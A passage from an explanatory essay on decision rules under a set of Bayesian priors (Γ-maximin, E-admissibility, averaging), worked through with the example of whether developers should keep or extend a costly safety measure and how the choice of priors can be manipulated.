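The probability that the average true effect at the three existing developers is a cut barely depends on τ, because their own counts are direct evidence about them. The probability of a cut at the fourth developer falls to 0.60.

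The most cautious way to use the table is to act only when the same choice is best under every prior. Keeping the costly measure has a higher value than dropping it in all six rows, so the developers should keep it. Whether to extend it depends on the prior, so this rule doesn't settle that choice. In practice, the default then applies, and the fourth developer goes without the measure. Somebody should choose that default deliberately, since waiting also has a downside if the measure works.

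*Γ-maximin*, named after the usual symbol for a set of priors, always gives an answer. It chooses the option whose worst expected value across the set is highest. The worst values are 0 for dropping, 11 for keeping and −8 for extending, so the developers should keep the measure where it is.

This rule suits decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, but a single extreme prior can determine the choice. Because of dilation, someone who follows the rule may also prefer not to look at free information. In the earlier example of two coins, suppose a bet costs 40 and pays 100 if they match. Before anyone sees either coin, the bet has an expected value of 10, so someone using Γ-maximin would accept it. Seeing the fair coin widens the range and lowers the worst expected value to −40, so they would then decline.

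A more permissive rule, *E-admissibility*, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Keeping is best under some priors and extending under others, but dropping is never best, so the rule excludes only dropping. The choice between the other two then depends on other considerations, such as which mistake would be easier to reverse. If the costs were 95 instead of 80, the rule would exclude nothing, because each of the three options would be best under some prior.

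If the measure costs 10 instead of 80, all of these rules favor extending it. Extending is worth at least 132 under every prior, compared with at most 87 for keeping and 0 for dropping. The probability of a cut at the fourth developer still ranges from 0.60 to 0.97, but it only has to exceed 0.10 to justify extending, so the choice of prior doesn't change the decision.

These values are crude because they treat all cuts as equally good and ignore the harm from an increase. If an increase were as harmful as a cut is good, the break-even probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.55 for the cheap measure and from 0.80 to 0.90 for the costly one. The recommendations would stay the same, but only narrowly, because the lowest relevant probabilities are 0.60 and 0.91.

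Doubts about recording matter more. If the reporting ratio could be as low as 0.6, the lowest probability of a cut at the existing three would be 0.73, and keeping the costly measure would be justified under only some of the priors.

The remaining option is to gather more data, and the table shows where to gather it. Suppose the fourth developer runs a pilot and gets the same counts as A, 8 incidents without the measure and 3 with it. The lower probability of a cut at that developer would rise from 0.60 to 0.91, enough to settle whether to install the costly measure there. For a fifth developer, it would rise only to 0.62. A company considering a costly measure will therefore usually learn more from its own small trial than from one more report by someone else. A pilot of the cheap measure could hardly change the decision, so it isn't worth delaying the measure to run one.

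### Can somebody choose the set to get the answer they want?

A company could manipulate the range in either direction through its choice of priors, even with correct arithmetic. One that would rather not pay for a safety measure could widen the set of priors until the evidence looked worthless, while one that sells the measure could narrow the set until the evidence looked conclusive.

| Change to the set | Probability that the average effect is a cut |
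|---|---|
| None | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Add the health-service sceptic (95% range 0.82 to 1.22) | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Allow τ up to 2 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
| Limit τ to 0.5 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Leave out the sceptical priors | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Leave out the sceptical priors and limit τ to 0.25 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

Fixing the set of priors in advance prevents a company from adjusting it to the result, but the company can still predict which way a wide or narrow set will push the answer. The best protection is to publish a table like this one with the range. It shows that the lower end of the range depends heavily on these choices and the upper end hardly at all. A critic can then dispute a particular limit, and a company that reported only the last row would have to justify leaving out sceptical priors.

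An outside body could also set one sceptical prior for all developers, much as Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought sceptical priors might suit drug regulators. A developer could then argue for a different prior, but would have to present it alongside the standard one.

### Would a single averaged prior decide better?

When a set of priors doesn't settle which action to take, the decision-maker can average the priors and act on the result, because a single prior always gives an answer. A decision-maker who does this will never refuse free information, can give a far-fetched prior very little weight, and doesn't let one extreme prior control the choice.

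Choosing the weights is difficult. In the example of the costly measure, if the six rows have equal weight, extending is worth 15 and keeping is worth 14. A decision-maker would then extend the measure to the fourth developer because of a one-unit difference, although the value of extending ranges from −8 to 34 across the rows. Slightly more weight on the sceptical rows would reverse the decision.

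Averaging the priors before the data arrive brings another problem, because a completely flat prior has no finite total and can't be averaged with the others. The analyst has to replace it with a wide prior, and the result depends on how wide it is. At τ = 0.5, an equal mixture of the sceptical prior and a normal prior with standard deviation 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the wide prior has a standard deviation of 10, the mixture gives 0.86. The wider prior spreads its probability over enormous effects that the data contradict, so the mixture shifts weight to the sceptical prior. A company that required 0.87 would approve the measure in the first case and reject it in the second, though few people would think to question the choice of width.

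A single decision-maker who is prepared to defend the weights given to the priors can reasonably average the results across them. But evidence about a safety measure usually has several audiences, including the developer, its competitors, regulators and users. Spiegelhalter makes the same point about medicine, where the people who run a trial are generally not the ones who act on it. If the developer publishes the range and the priors behind it, each group can compute its own average.
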